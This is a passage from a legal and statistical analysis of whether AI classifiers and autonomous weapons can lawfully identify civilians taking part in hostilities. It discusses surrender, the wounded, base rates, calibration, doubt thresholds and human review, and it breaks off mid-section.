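One way to separate the two kinds of context is to ask whether the evidence would have been different if the same man had committed the same theft for another purpose. He would usually have driven somewhere else, but his clan would have been the same. A call an hour before the theft about where to leave the crates is evidence about this act, while a commander's number that has been in his phone for two years is mostly evidence about whom he knows.

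Longer surveillance collects evidence of both conduct and identity. A drone that follows a man for a week may record a handover of weapons, but it will also record where he sleeps, where he prays and which relatives he visits. A program trained only to reduce errors will use all of it.

Past conduct is harder to classify. Salim Hamdan's earlier deliveries of munitions would have been on his record whatever he meant to do with the two missiles in his vehicle, but the commission that judged his case reasonably considered them. Unlike clan membership, they are also acts. Such a history is part of what the law requires when the attacker has to prove a continuous combat function, but it can only support other evidence when the question is whether a civilian is participating now.

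### Whether numbers can capture the legal test

The ICRC argues that assessments of status, conduct, intent and causality are qualitative, and that nobody can reduce them to formulae or numerical values for a target profile. It adds that human movement and behaviour in war can combine in an infinite number of ways.

Lawyers who knew every fact about a man building bombs for a stockpile could still disagree about whether an attacker may target him. That disagreement is a stronger reason to doubt that a classifier could learn who may be targeted than the infinite variety of human conduct. Handwritten fives also vary infinitely, and nobody has a formula that covers them all, but networks learn to recognise them from examples because people agree about which digits are fives. A program trained on answers from the ICRC or the Pentagon would reproduce the position of whichever one supplied them.

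A score also doesn't show whether the evidence is good enough to justify an attack, so somebody has to decide that. The ICRC is therefore right that a target profile can't replace the legal judgment. But a program could estimate facts the judgment depends on, such as where the van is likely to go.

The ICRC also argues that the person who activates an autonomous weapon must be satisfied in advance that every strike it may make will be lawful, without knowing whom it will meet. Someone who releases a drone to search an area for two hours can't know who will be trying to surrender in the second hour. This argument applies only to autonomous weapons, and the paper does not cover decision-support systems. The argument would also be weaker if the weapon itself could reliably recognise changes such as an attempt to surrender. The paper allows for this possibility, concluding only that it is "difficult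 to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations.

Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, reached a similar conclusion. Winter granted that machines might already observe and recognise things better than people, but thought they had much less capacity for judgement based on situational awareness, or understanding what is happening around them. On this argument, weapons built with the technology of 2020 would be unlawful, but later ones might not be. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, had linked the same capacity to whether autonomous weapons could be lawful at UN weapons talks four years earlier.

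*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* tries to avoid the difficult judgments by giving the machine an easier task. Where fighters and civilians look alike, the weapon would hold fire until someone commits a violent act. It would need to determine whether a person is armed and whether he is using his weapon in a way that makes him a target, such as pointing it at friendly troops. The article treats both as object recognition. It concedes that lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone, suppliers and bomb-planters are hard to detect, and says a conservative program would treat them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence.

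This is a sensible trade, because it gives up many lawful targets to avoid most cases in which purpose is hidden. According to the article, such a rule is unlikely to target people the law protects, but the herder who fires at soldiers looting his cattle meets both conditions. A soldier under fire could shoot back in self-defence without deciding whether the herder was participating in hostilities. That justification doesn't apply to a drone that nobody is shooting at, unless it is protecting someone else.

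### Making the law more objective

Armies could also change how they apply the law so that software can handle it, and Vestner (2024) predicts in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that they will. Commanders now work with open-ended standards, such as what a reasonable commander would do, but programs need explicit parameters. Vestner expects armies to define in advance which scenarios count as direct participation in hostilities, and to infer participation from people's behaviour or its effects. He compares this with signature strikes. He thinks the definitions will spread to decisions that people make without AI, because one set of rules is simpler for an army to use. Allies might also adopt them, which would make the law more definite.

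Such definitions could make a program's results look much better than they are. Suppose an army defines taking weapons from a base at night as direct participation. If a program correctly flagged 100 people for doing this, its test results would show no errors even if 30 of them were ordinary thieves, because the definition wrongly counts such thieves as participants. If the army published its definitions, outsiders could at least criticise them, which they could not properly do with the secret signatures the United States used in Pakistan.

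Vestner also says that observers can establish harm and direct causation objectively, but that belligerent nexus is difficult because it is closely tied to a person's perceived intent. This underestimates the difficulty of causation, as the ammunition driver shows, and overstates the role of intent. Critics of autonomous weapons sometimes argue that machines can't apply the law because they can't attribute mental states to people. That argument is weaker if nexus depends on the objective purpose of an operation, because the difficulty is then a lack of facts about the plan, which people face too.

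### Reasoning models and Winter's premise

The research on machine abilities that Winter cites includes programs that learned to play Atari games and Go and one that screened mammograms. None of these programs could read a legal standard and apply it to a description of events. The vision-language models of 2026 can, and they can write out their reasoning before they answer. Winter's premise is out of date on this point, but it is less clear how reliably these models would judge evidence from a war.

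The tests described earlier suggest that machines may now be worse at recognition than at judgement, the reverse of Winter's division. Longer reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much more with mathematics than with pictures, and Gemini 3 Pro often failed to tell similar movements apart. Winter conceded too much about machines' ability to recognise acts, as opposed to objects.

Mathematical questions are an imperfect substitute for legal ones because a mathematical question contains everything needed to answer it. A more direct test would give a model the evidence from a case like Hamdan's and change one fact at a time, such as his nationality or the direction of his vehicle, to see which changes affect its answer.

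Better reasoning could bring a program closer to the lowest possible error, for instance by connecting a phone call with a van's route. It could also help the program identify when it needs another source to answer. But it can't infer a destination from a video that contains no sign of one. Even long reasoning can reach a wrong conclusion if it starts from a false assumption. The crew over Uruzgan, for example, had explanations for both the missing weapons and the convoy's change of direction.

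### Surrender

Additional Protocol I protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. An attacker who misses the signal has no defence if he should have recognised it, but there is no single agreed way to give it. Soldiers may put down their weapons and raise their hands, wave a white flag or call out. Aircraft can waggle their wings, and ships can lower their flags. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. The difference may not matter much for a man who walks forward alone with a flag, because the law of war also protects envoys who come to negotiate. But the soldiers in the trench behind him have surrendered only if the flag is a sign of surrender.

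Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could recognise surrender, but expects this to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. He suggests that a weapon might identify enemy troops by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Such a weapon could still classify a man as an enemy after he laid his rifle at his feet and raised his hands. To recognise his surrender, it would have to detect that he had dropped the rifle and left cover, which Sparrow considers much harder than finding him.

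He also argues that recognising surrender means recognising intentions, because the signals vary between countries and types of unit. In his account, a surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that the enemy could not reasonably miss it.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the soldier must express himself clearly, so the attacker does not have to work out what the soldier secretly wants. The usual gestures also leave him less able to fight. This view is closer to the Protocol's wording. A machine would still need to know what a gesture means in a particular war, but it could learn that convention. The reply is less helpful when the movement itself is unclear. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier putting down his weapon to surrender and another about to shoulder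 his and fire, who might look similar to a sensor for a moment.

### Evidence that machines can recognise it

The same article says that machines can reliably recognise patterns such as laying down arms and raising hands, and that some weapons already do so. However, its endnote says only that certain South Korean defence systems "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender, and it cites two accounts from 2015.

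Devitt and colleagues (2023), in *Developing a trusted human-AI network for humanitarian benefit*, show three pictures in which a classifier has labelled a person with a white flag, a person with his hands behind his head, and two people with raised hands and a rifle lying apart from them. They suggest that a program could detect surrender by recognising that a person has held a gun, discarded it and then raised his hands. Such a program could recognise surrender even when a rifle lay at the man's feet, provided that it could follow him throughout. Vestner cites this work when he says trials have shown that people who surrender can be identified. The three pictures show that the task is possible, but they don't show how often the program would miss a surrender in smoke or at a distance.

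Devitt and colleagues propose a program that could only stop attacks, which they call a minimally just machine, in contrast to one that decides when killing is right. If it detected protected people whom the operator had missed, it would save them, and if it wrongly detected a surrender, the army would lose a strike. Such a program would not have to understand the whole law of targeting, and even one that recognised only half of all surrenders could save lives if operators did not become less careful because of it.

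Developers need labelled examples of surrender to train such a program. *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset* (Shatnawi, 2026) provides 7,985 images, many of them of soldiers, for training programs to detect objects from drones. Its four classes are tank, drone, people and soldier. A detector trained on those labels has no category for a soldier with his hands up, so at best it would label him a soldier.

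Both sides say that soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones and robots. *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, describes a drone that helped a trapped Ukrainian soldier reach Russian lines to surrender. *Nächste Demütigung für Wladimir Putin*, on a German news site, reports that Russian soldiers are apparently surrendering to Ukrainian drones. In October 2026, Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* reported the Ukrainian army's statement that it had captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in a Donbas operation for which it had placed ground robots behind Russian lines.

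Each side has an interest in publicising the other's surrenders, so the details are uncertain. People controlled the robots in the Donbas remotely, so the operation suggests that a camera can show a person enough to recognise surrender, but it is not evidence that a program can do the same. A program that recognised 95% of surrenders would have missed about a dozen of the 250 men.

One advantage of a machine in these situations is that it can take more time. A soldier who faces an armed man may have a second to decide whether to shoot, but a drone can hover, ask him by loudspeaker to step away from his rifle and wait for him to do it. If waiting is a mistake, the drone's side may lose only the drone, although it could lose more if the man attacks nearby troops.

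Devitt and colleagues also suggest radio beacons or text messages that soldiers could use to surrender. A coded signal would be much easier for a machine to interpret than a gesture. But many soldiers would have no beacon, or would not dare carry one in case their own side found it, so a weapon that relied on beacons would still have to recognise when soldiers without them were surrendering.

### Wounds and unconsciousness

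A soldier lies face down in a field and does not move. He is a lawful target if he is asleep, but attacking him is forbidden if he is unconscious from a wound. He may also be dead, or lying in wait with a rifle beneath him. He may look the same in an image in all four cases, so even the best possible program could often misjudge from the image whether he may be attacked, even if it recognises "lying down" every time.

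Earlier video would help distinguish a wounded man from a sleeping one. He is probably wounded if it shows an explosion beside him a minute earlier, and probably asleep if it shows him unrolling a sleeping bag. A weapon that arrives after these events will not have that video.

The ICRC points out that wounded soldiers may gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical care. A program might mistake either for hostile behaviour, particularly if the wounded people in its training data were all lying still.

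*Ongoing Work*, by NASA engineers Slagel, Lehman and colleagues, addresses a related civilian problem. It describes a prototype dataset for recognising people's stance from low-flying drones that would reach an emergency before the medical crew. A rescue drone that mistakes a sleeper for a casualty wastes a few minutes, but a weapon would need to almost never mistake a casualty for someone fit to fight, even though the casualty might be wearing camouflage and trying to stay hidden.

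Most wounded soldiers carry no protective sign. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) cites recent conflicts in which drones dropped munitions on apparently wounded soldiers, and says that weapons would have to distinguish them from soldiers lying in ambush. It proposes moving some of the responsibility from the person who should display an emblem to the attacker, whose systems would have to recognise that the person needs protection.

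How much an attacker must notice depends on his position. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that a wound alone does not protect a soldier, since he may go on fighting, and that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. Infantry clearing a trench can hear a wounded man screaming and see that he has no weapon, but a pilot strafing the trench can't, and may lawfully hit him. Under the article's approach, the same standard would apply to an autonomous weapon, based on its distance and sensors.

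The article argues that this does not reward armies for buying weapons with poor sensors, because a weapon's limitations are no excuse and restrict where commanders may use it. It also accepts that a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A weapon may therefore need some ability to recognise the wounded, or its users may have to limit it to a single strike so that it can't return to kill the people it has injured. The ICRC considers the danger of breaking this rule greatest with swarms, where one drone may wound a man and the next may find him seconds later.

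### Feigned surrender and civilian disguise

Soldiers sometimes pretend to surrender so they can attack an enemy who has stopped firing. The Protocol forbids this as perfidy, along with killing, injuring or capturing an enemy while pretending to be a civilian. Both exploit the enemy's respect for the law and make real surrenders and real civilians less believable.

Sparrow argues that a weapon must be able to tell a real intention to surrender from a false one. Otherwise soldiers could raise their hands whenever it appeared and pick up their rifles when it had gone. But the law does not require an attacker to detect a false surrender in advance. A man who raises his hands is protected only as long as he commits no hostile act, so a machine could hold fire while his hands are up and treat him as a target again if he reaches for his rifle. Some soldiers would exploit this, but a drone that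 stayed until troops arrived would make it harder to do so, and one that sent back video would give prosecutors evidence.

Surrender is difficult to judge when a unit has appeared to fake it before. Sparrow notes that an attacker may sometimes fire on a unit that signals surrender if it is reasonable to conclude that the signal is false. After an apparent deception, the attacker must be confident that the unit 's first surrender was deliberately false and that it has the same intention now. One frightened soldier may have fired while the others meant to give up. A weapon programmed never to fire on a unit that signals surrender would lose some engagements to units that fake it, but would not shoot people for what their comrades had done.

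Objects can give false signals too. Devitt and colleagues consider a tank with a red cross painted on its side, and say a program should also recognise the tank's shape and detect the contradiction. This check works less well for a van, because armies and hospitals both use vans.

Civilian disguise raises the lowest error rate a classifier can achieve. Suppose 1,000 men carrying farm tools walk along a road each day, and 20 of them are fighters. A rule that treats everyone with tools as a farmer is wrong 2% of the time. If another 80 fighters learn of the rule and join them carrying hoes, it is wrong about 100 of 1,080 men, or 9%. No other rule based only on the tools would make fewer errors. An army that attacked everyone carrying tools would kill nearly ten farmers for every fighter.

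A rule based on violent acts is harder to evade, because a fighter can't shoot at troops while behaving like a farmer. It would still miss a fighter who uses his hoe to bury a roadside bomb.

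## Deciding under doubt

When fighters and farmers look alike, every rule for telling them apart misclassifies some people, so somebody has to decide how sure an attacker must be before firing. A classifier's score can inform that decision, but a score of 0.9 often doesn't mean the person is 90% likely to be a lawful target.

### Base rates

Suppose a program watches 10,000 people in a district on a day when 100 of them are taking a direct part in hostilities. It flags 95% of the participants (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). It therefore flags 95 participants and misses 5. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 people, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 people it flags, or 16%, are participants.

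As with SKYNET, false alarms outnumber correct ones because the program searches for a small group among many people. The base rate is the share of participants among all the people observed. In this table, the program stays the same and only the base rate changes.

| Participants among 10,000 people | Participants it flags | Others it flags | Participants as a share of those it flags | Specificity needed to raise that share to 90% |
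|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% | 89.4% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | about 500 | 2% | 99.99% |

The same program could be useful near a front line that most civilians have left but disastrous in a market town. In the district with 100 participants, a specificity of 99.9% would mean about ten false alarms among the 9,900 people who are not participants.

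Armies rarely know the base rate. Nobody has counted the fighters in the district, and the estimate probably comes from the intelligence service that wants to use the program. If its analysts believe that 1,000 people are participating when the true number is 100, they will think a flagged person is 68% likely to be a participant, when the actual probability is 16%.

An identity proxy can also improve the figures without adding any knowledge of conduct. Suppose half the 10,000 people are male and all 100 participants are men. If the program is applied only to men, it flags 95 participants and 245 others, so the share of flagged people who are participants rises from 16% to 28%. No woman is now at risk of a false alarm, which is a gain, but an innocent man still has the same 5% chance of one.

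### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a person is a participant. An attack on him is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and C_FP is the cost of that mistake, a false positive. Holding fire is a mistake with probability *p*, and C_FN is the cost of missing a participant, a false negative. Attacking has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to

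*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as missing a participant, an attacker should act only when the probability that the target is a participant is above 90%. If killing a civilian is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99%. Each person the program flags in the district has only a 16% chance of being a participant, so attacking all of them would make sense only if missing a participant were more than five times as bad as killing a civilian.

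The harm from missing a participant depends on what he is about to do and whether anyone can stop him another way. Missing a lookout whom soldiers could arrest tomorrow does little harm, while missing a man about to detonate a bomb in a crowd could lead to a hundred deaths. With C_FN at 100 and C_FP at 1, following the formula would mean killing anyone with more than a 1% chance of being the bomber. Few people would accept that, and the law's rule on doubt exists partly to forbid it. The formula shows how C_FN and C_FP affect the threshold, but it can't determine their values or whose lives an attacker may put at risk.

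### Calibration

The cost rule requires a probability, and a classifier's score is a probability only if the classifier is calibrated. In a calibrated classifier, about 90% of the people given a score of 0.9 are participants, and likewise for every other score. Developers can check this by taking 1,000 test cases with scores near 0.9 and counting the participants. If they find 700 instead of about 900, the classifier is overconfident, and they can correct it by converting 0.9 to 0.7.

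A program can be calibrated without being accurate. One that gave all 10,000 people in the district a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling participants from other people. A program can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for particular groups. Suppose 1,000 people score 0.9 and 900 of them are participants, as calibration requires. If 100 of the 1,000 are armed herders and only 40 of those herders are participating, then 0.9 is far too high for the herders and slightly too low for everyone else.

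Distribution shift can ruin calibration in two ways, and the one that is much easier to repair is a change in the base rate. If developers calibrated the program on test clips of which half showed participants, a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1. In the district, the odds before anyone looks at the video are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11. The man with a score of 0.9 is about 8% likely to be a participant. Anyone who knows the new base rate can make this correction with simple arithmetic.

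A change in what the evidence means is harder to handle. In the invented clips, the program gave a score of 0.68 to men who looked like fighters but moved like people doing harmless work, and 68% of them were fighters. In a district where appearance matches conduct only 60% of the time, 14% of such men are fighters. The program still gives them 0.68, and developers would need correctly labelled cases from the new district to discover the error.

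Checking a classifier's scores requires cases in which the person's true status is known, and those are hard to get in a war. The army may learn who somebody was only if it investigates after killing him. If its records list dead farmers as militants unless somebody proves otherwise, developers who check the scores against those records will conclude that the classifier is well calibrated.

### Declining to decide

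A program that sorts people into targets and non-targets can also abstain, leaving the case to a person or waiting for more evidence. In a decision-support system, the uncertain cases would go to an analyst. An autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its operator can abstain only by holding fire.

The rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss also applies to this choice. Suppose a wrongful attack is a loss of 99, a missed participant is a loss of 1, and referring a case to an analyst who always finds the answer is a loss of 0.2 in time and effort. If *p* is the probability that the person is a participant, clearing him has an expected loss of *p*, so the program should clear him when *p* is below 20%. Attacking has an expected loss of 99 × (1 − *p*), which falls below 0.2 only when *p* exceeds 99.8%. The program should refer everyone in between to the analyst. Without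 that option the threshold for attack would be 99%, so the program should require more certainty before attacking when it can refer the case.

Soldiers call something similar tactical patience. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road that troops often used and suspected them of laying a bomb. Nothing forced the crew to fire at once, so it moved to look from another angle and saw that the two were children. Lewis and Ilachinski, of the research organisation CNA, think AI might help by pausing an attack when certain risk factors are present.

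Abstention protects people only if the program becomes less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and after a distribution shift it may not. Developers can add a separate check on whether an image differs from the training data, which might flag snow or an unfamiliar camera. It would probably not flag the herder, because the training data included many images of men with rifles.

### The rule on doubt

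Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The ICRC's *Civilian person* states this rule for wars between states and gives no equivalent in its definition for wars with armed groups. The ICRC's 2009 guidance adds a presumption of protection when it is unclear whether a civilian is participating in hostilities. Neither text gives a figure for how much doubt should stop an attack.

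The United States long denied that the rule bound it. Its 2015 Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, according to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024). The Pentagon reasoned that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix with civilians. After academics and members of Congress criticized this position, the Pentagon reversed it in July 2023 and adopted a presumption that the available information can rebut.

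The revised manual gives commanders wide latitude to attack when in doubt. A commander must have an "honest and genuine belief" that the person is a lawful target, but may then attack "even if they have some doubt" after taking feasible precautions. "Mere speculation" is not enough, and a belief based only on the person being a man of military age counts as speculation. But age and sex "may be relevant", so a commander may combine them with other information.

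The manual lists what makes an assessment reasonable: the time and resources available, the risks to civilians from an error, the risks to friendly forces, and the military advantage expected. This is close to a verbal statement of the cost rule, in which the risk to civilians corresponds to C_FP, and the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage largely make up C_FN. The requirement of honest belief adds a minimum probability that the formula lacks. A commander who knew that the man in front of him had a 16% chance of being a participant could hardly believe that he was one, however serious the consequences of missing him might be.

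Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, argued in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (Duke University, 2023) that the revision's presumption could endanger both civilians and warfighters. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* objected that nobody had indicated how much information it takes to rebut the presumption. Voss, in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (2023), thought the changes created confusion about how to implement them.

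A presumption also doesn't narrow a broad definition of who may be attacked. The manual still counts civilians as participants if they "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to fight, wording that two members of Congress called a global outlier. Under that wording, a commander who has no doubt about what a supplier is doing could attack someone whom the ICRC would protect.

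### Why no treaty states a percentage

Article 57 of the Protocol also obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) traces how states arrived at this wording. One draft required attackers to ensure that they had correctly identified their targets. The British delegate objected that such an absolute duty was unrealistic, and the conference settled on a duty to make an effort. The ICRC had proposed flexible wording so that each state could work out the details for its own forces.

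States have since worked them out differently. The table shows how the standards Sari collects apply to a man who is 60% likely to be a participant, when nobody can learn more about him in time.

| Source | Standard | The man at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | Seek more information even if the doubt is slight | Protected |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | Probably protected |
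| Norway | More likely than not | Open to attack |
| United Kingdom | Benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" | Depends on whether 40% is substantial |
| United States | Honest belief, beyond mere speculation | Depends on the circumstances and the commander's belief |

Only Norway's standard translates directly into a number. Sari says most lawyers regard the ICRC's standard as unrealistic because intelligence in war is hardly ever complete. He thinks the search for a fixed threshold is misconceived, since the certainty required should vary with the military advantage and the risk from misidentifying someone. The cost rule also implies that the threshold should vary, because any one percentage is right for only one ratio of costs.

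A percentage threshold would also be easy to manipulate. The same man might be 16% likely to be a participant when counted among all the people the program flagged, 28% likely among the men it flagged, and 60% likely among the men it flagged near a suspect house. Each figure could be correct for the group it describes, and an attacker who needed 50% could choose the last one. Attackers might also start to treat the threshold as permission to attack. If the threshold were 90% and an army made 1,000 attacks, each at exactly 90%, it would expect to strike about 100 people by mistake without ever breaking the rule.

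The argument for setting a numerical threshold in law is that the software already needs one. Someone must choose the value above which a program flags a person or a weapon fires, and if the law leaves it open, that may be an engineer, or an officer who has too few targets. Publishing the figure would let outsiders criticise the choice, make it harder to lower the threshold quietly when a war goes badly, and give testers something to measure against.

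These arguments are stronger for programs than for soldiers. When a soldier says he was 90% sure, he is describing a feeling that nobody can check against a thousand similar cases. Developers can check a program's score of 0.9 that way, at least in conditions like those of the test. A minimum for machine scores would also leave commanders free to demand more when circumstances call for it. But the minimum would mean little unless the army had to show that the scores were calibrated where it was using them.

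### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari, a law professor at Exeter, divides the duty to verify into four activities. The attacker gathers information about a possible target and assesses how reliable that information is. He also decides whether the target falls into a category that the law allows him to attack (legal characterisation), and confirms that what he is about to hit is the person or thing he assessed (individuation).

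He analyses two cases modelled on real weapons, both aimed at objects. One is the radar-hunting Harpy drone. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set the certainty required for a match. The weapon then detects signals, compares them with the library and selects a particular radar. Its task is fairly simple because the signal itself defines the target.

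The other case is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that learns to recognise targets in images. Sari imagines sending such a weapon to find mobile air defences and artillery in unknown positions. It must use learned features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two correspond. It must also track the chosen vehicle until impact. Sari adds that if the weapon could adjust its own target profiles, it would be hard to tell whether it was applying a legal category or changing it.

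The last column of this table extends his analysis to people.

| Part of verification | Weapon that seeks radars | Weapon that recognises vehicles | Weapon that seeks civilians taking part in hostilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Machine detects signals | Machine collects images | Machine sees acts, but may need calls, history or a destination |
| Reliability assessment | Machine compares signals with a library | Machine scores a match on learned features | Machine scores a match, with few reliable labels to calibrate it |
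| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch | People can define the category, but somebody must still apply it to each act |
| Individuation | Machine, by the signal | Machine, by tracking the vehicle | Machine, by tracking one person among many |

Sari sees nothing in Article 57 that reserves any of the four parts for humans. A machine could in principle carry out all of them if it met the required standard and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. But if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can, the law requires them to take part, other things being equal.

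Sari uses this to criticise the ICRC's position that people must make every legal assessment before they activate the weapon. An operator who launches a weapon that will find its own target can't verify that target, because there isn't a particular one yet. Taken strictly, Sari argues, the ICRC's view would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. The ICRC would restrict the targets, area and duration so tightly that the operator can assess every possible strike in advance. That is plausible for radars in an empty desert, but Sari has a point that even there, the weapon makes the final match between an object and the kind of target it was set to strike.

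His argument is harder to apply to people. An enemy radar is a lawful target because of what it is, so humans can finish the legal work before launch. They can't do this for "civilians directly participating in hostilities", because whether a man with a shovel belongs in that category depends on facts that nobody knows until the weapon detects him. So the weapon would have to do part of the legal characterisation itself.

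Sari also argues that a weapon which holds fire below a set level of confidence is applying the rule on doubt, just as a soldier would. This is right if the weapon's confidence is calibrated. With a threshold of 0.6, a weapon that was 0.68 confident that a man was a fighter would attack him even if the actual chance was 14%, although a well-informed commander would spare him without hesitation.

What is feasible depends on the staff and equipment an army provides, and governments can reduce both. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished "civilian environment teams", which were meant to limit harm to civilians. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that US forces have killed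 hundreds of noncombatants since he gutted the military's civilian-harm programme, and that he may partly restore it. The timing alone doesn't prove that the cuts caused the deaths.

### How people misidentify targets

Lewis and his colleagues at CNA have analysed about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. US forces in Afghanistan had assumed that such harm was collateral damage, meaning that they had attacked a real enemy and hit civilians nearby. Lewis and Ilachinski explain that in about half the cases, the forces had mistaken civilians for the enemy. Measures based on the wrong assumption failed between 2006 and 2008. After commanders changed their rules in response to CNA's analysis, harm to civilians fell by 20% within a year.

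Lewis and Ilachinski distinguish two ways of misidentifying someone. In a misperception, soldiers mistake civilians for a threat because of how they look or behave. At some checkpoints, soldiers warned approaching drivers with green lasers. The drivers took green to mean go and kept coming, so the soldiers fired. In a misassociation, soldiers have correct information about an enemy but attach it to someone else, for example when a surveillance camera loses one vehicle and picks up another.

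Software may be better suited to the second problem. Checking whether a car is the same one the camera was following an hour ago requires no judgement about anyone's purpose, and Lewis and Ilachinski recommend it as an early use of AI. But this check would not have saved Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul if the operators were following the wrong white Corolla from the start.

CNA's figure of one half is often useful as a warning against trusting human judgement, but it is a share of the incidents that harmed civilians, not an error rate. Nobody counted the civilians whom soldiers looked at and correctly left alone, so the figure cannot be compared with a program's 5% false alarm rate.

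In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in good faith while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio calls indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. He authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

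This was friendly fire against American soldiers, but an attacker could make the same mistake about civilians. The intercepts were evidence that enemies were near, but not that they were at that spot. Once everyone expected an attack, the snipers and gunners may have been confirming one another's assumption. Three sources provide much less evidence when they share an assumption.

Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, because machines compute and don't judge. He also thinks a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His experience supports the second point better than the first, since the human judgement that day was wrong. But this one case can't show whether a machine with the same information would have done better.

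### Whether a reviewer can correct the program

Many armies promise that a person will review what a program proposes. How much this helps depends partly on whether the reviewer thinks independently of the machine. Reviewers may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when there are good reasons to doubt it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on advice also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser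 was said to be.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them trust it more than they should. This is only a possibility, because the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Its participants were members of the public, and identifying aircraft is easier than working out what a man with a shovel is doing. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that putting any human at the end of the process is enough.

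Even a reviewer with no automation bias may be unable to help. But he would help a lot if he were right 95% of the time about both participants and others, and his errors were independent of the program's. Of the 590 people the program flagged in the district, he would approve about 90 of the 95 participants and 25 of the 495 others. Participants would then make up 78% of the people he approved, compared with 16% of those flagged, though he would still wrongly approve roughly one person for every four he approved correctly.

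Now suppose that 400 of the 495 others were flagged because they carried rifles, and that the reviewer also treats a rifle as proof of participation. He approves all 400. He clears 90 of the remaining 95 and confirms the same 90 participants. Although he has looked carefully at every case, he has hardly changed the result, and 18% of the people he approves are participants.

The officer could judge better with evidence the program did not have, such as a call about a delivery or a longer video that shows the cattle. Sari notes that Denmark's military manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. An officer who sees only the phone habits that produced a score can check whether the records are accurate, but not whether those habits are related to fighting. Checking the target's sex, as was reportedly done with Lavender, was an even weaker test.

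Wolf argues that the duty to verify also applies before this point, including when developers choose the method and features for classifying people. These choices limit what a reviewer can see. If he usually reviews only the people the program flags, he has no chance to notice the participants it missed.

Seeing the program's score first can influence how an officer interprets everything else, so an army could have him record his own judgement before he sees it. It would also have to give him enough time for each person. One officer could review all 590 people in a little over three hours at 20 seconds each, but he would need 295 hours at half an hour each, which is not long for tracing a route and listening to calls.

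## Testing for reliance on conduct, and proposed legal limits

An army could test whether a program relies on conduct before any officer has to review the people it flags. Testers need clips in which what people do varies independently of how they look. Overall accuracy can't show whether the program relies on conduct, and worst-group accuracy can reveal a failure but not always which feature caused it.

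### A two-by-two test

To test a company's claim that its program flags people who are attacking someone, testers could recruit 1,000 actors, give each a rifle, and film each one four times with the same camera in the same field. In two clips the actor fires at a patrol, once in a camouflage jacket and once in a farmer's shirt. In the other two he walks with the rifle over his shoulder, again once in each outfit. The rifle, the patrol and a few goats are in every clip, so the program can't succeed by detecting any of them. The jacket should be one that local civilians also wear, because a real enemy uniform is legitimate evidence of status and needs a separate test.

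The three rules from the invented clips would give these results if the program treated the jacket as the sign of a fighter.

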